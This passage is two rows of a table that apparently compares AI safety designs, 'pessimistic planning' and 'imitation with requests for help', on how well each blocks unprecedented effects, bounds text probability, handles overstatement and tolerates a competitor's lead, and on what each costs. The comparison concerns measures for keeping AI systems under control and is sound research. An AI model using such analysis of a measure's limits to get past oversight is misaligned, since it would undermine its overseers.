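| Pessimistic planning | Blocks unprecedented effects | Blocks unprecedented effects | Stops overstatement, not understatement | Tolerates a lead if *b* is close enough to 1 | Blocks useful novelty too |
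| Imitation with requests for help | At most doubles the chance of any text | At most doubles the chance of any text | Disagreement leads to a test | Tolerates a lead if α is small enough | Little better than the demonstrator, and possibly many requests |
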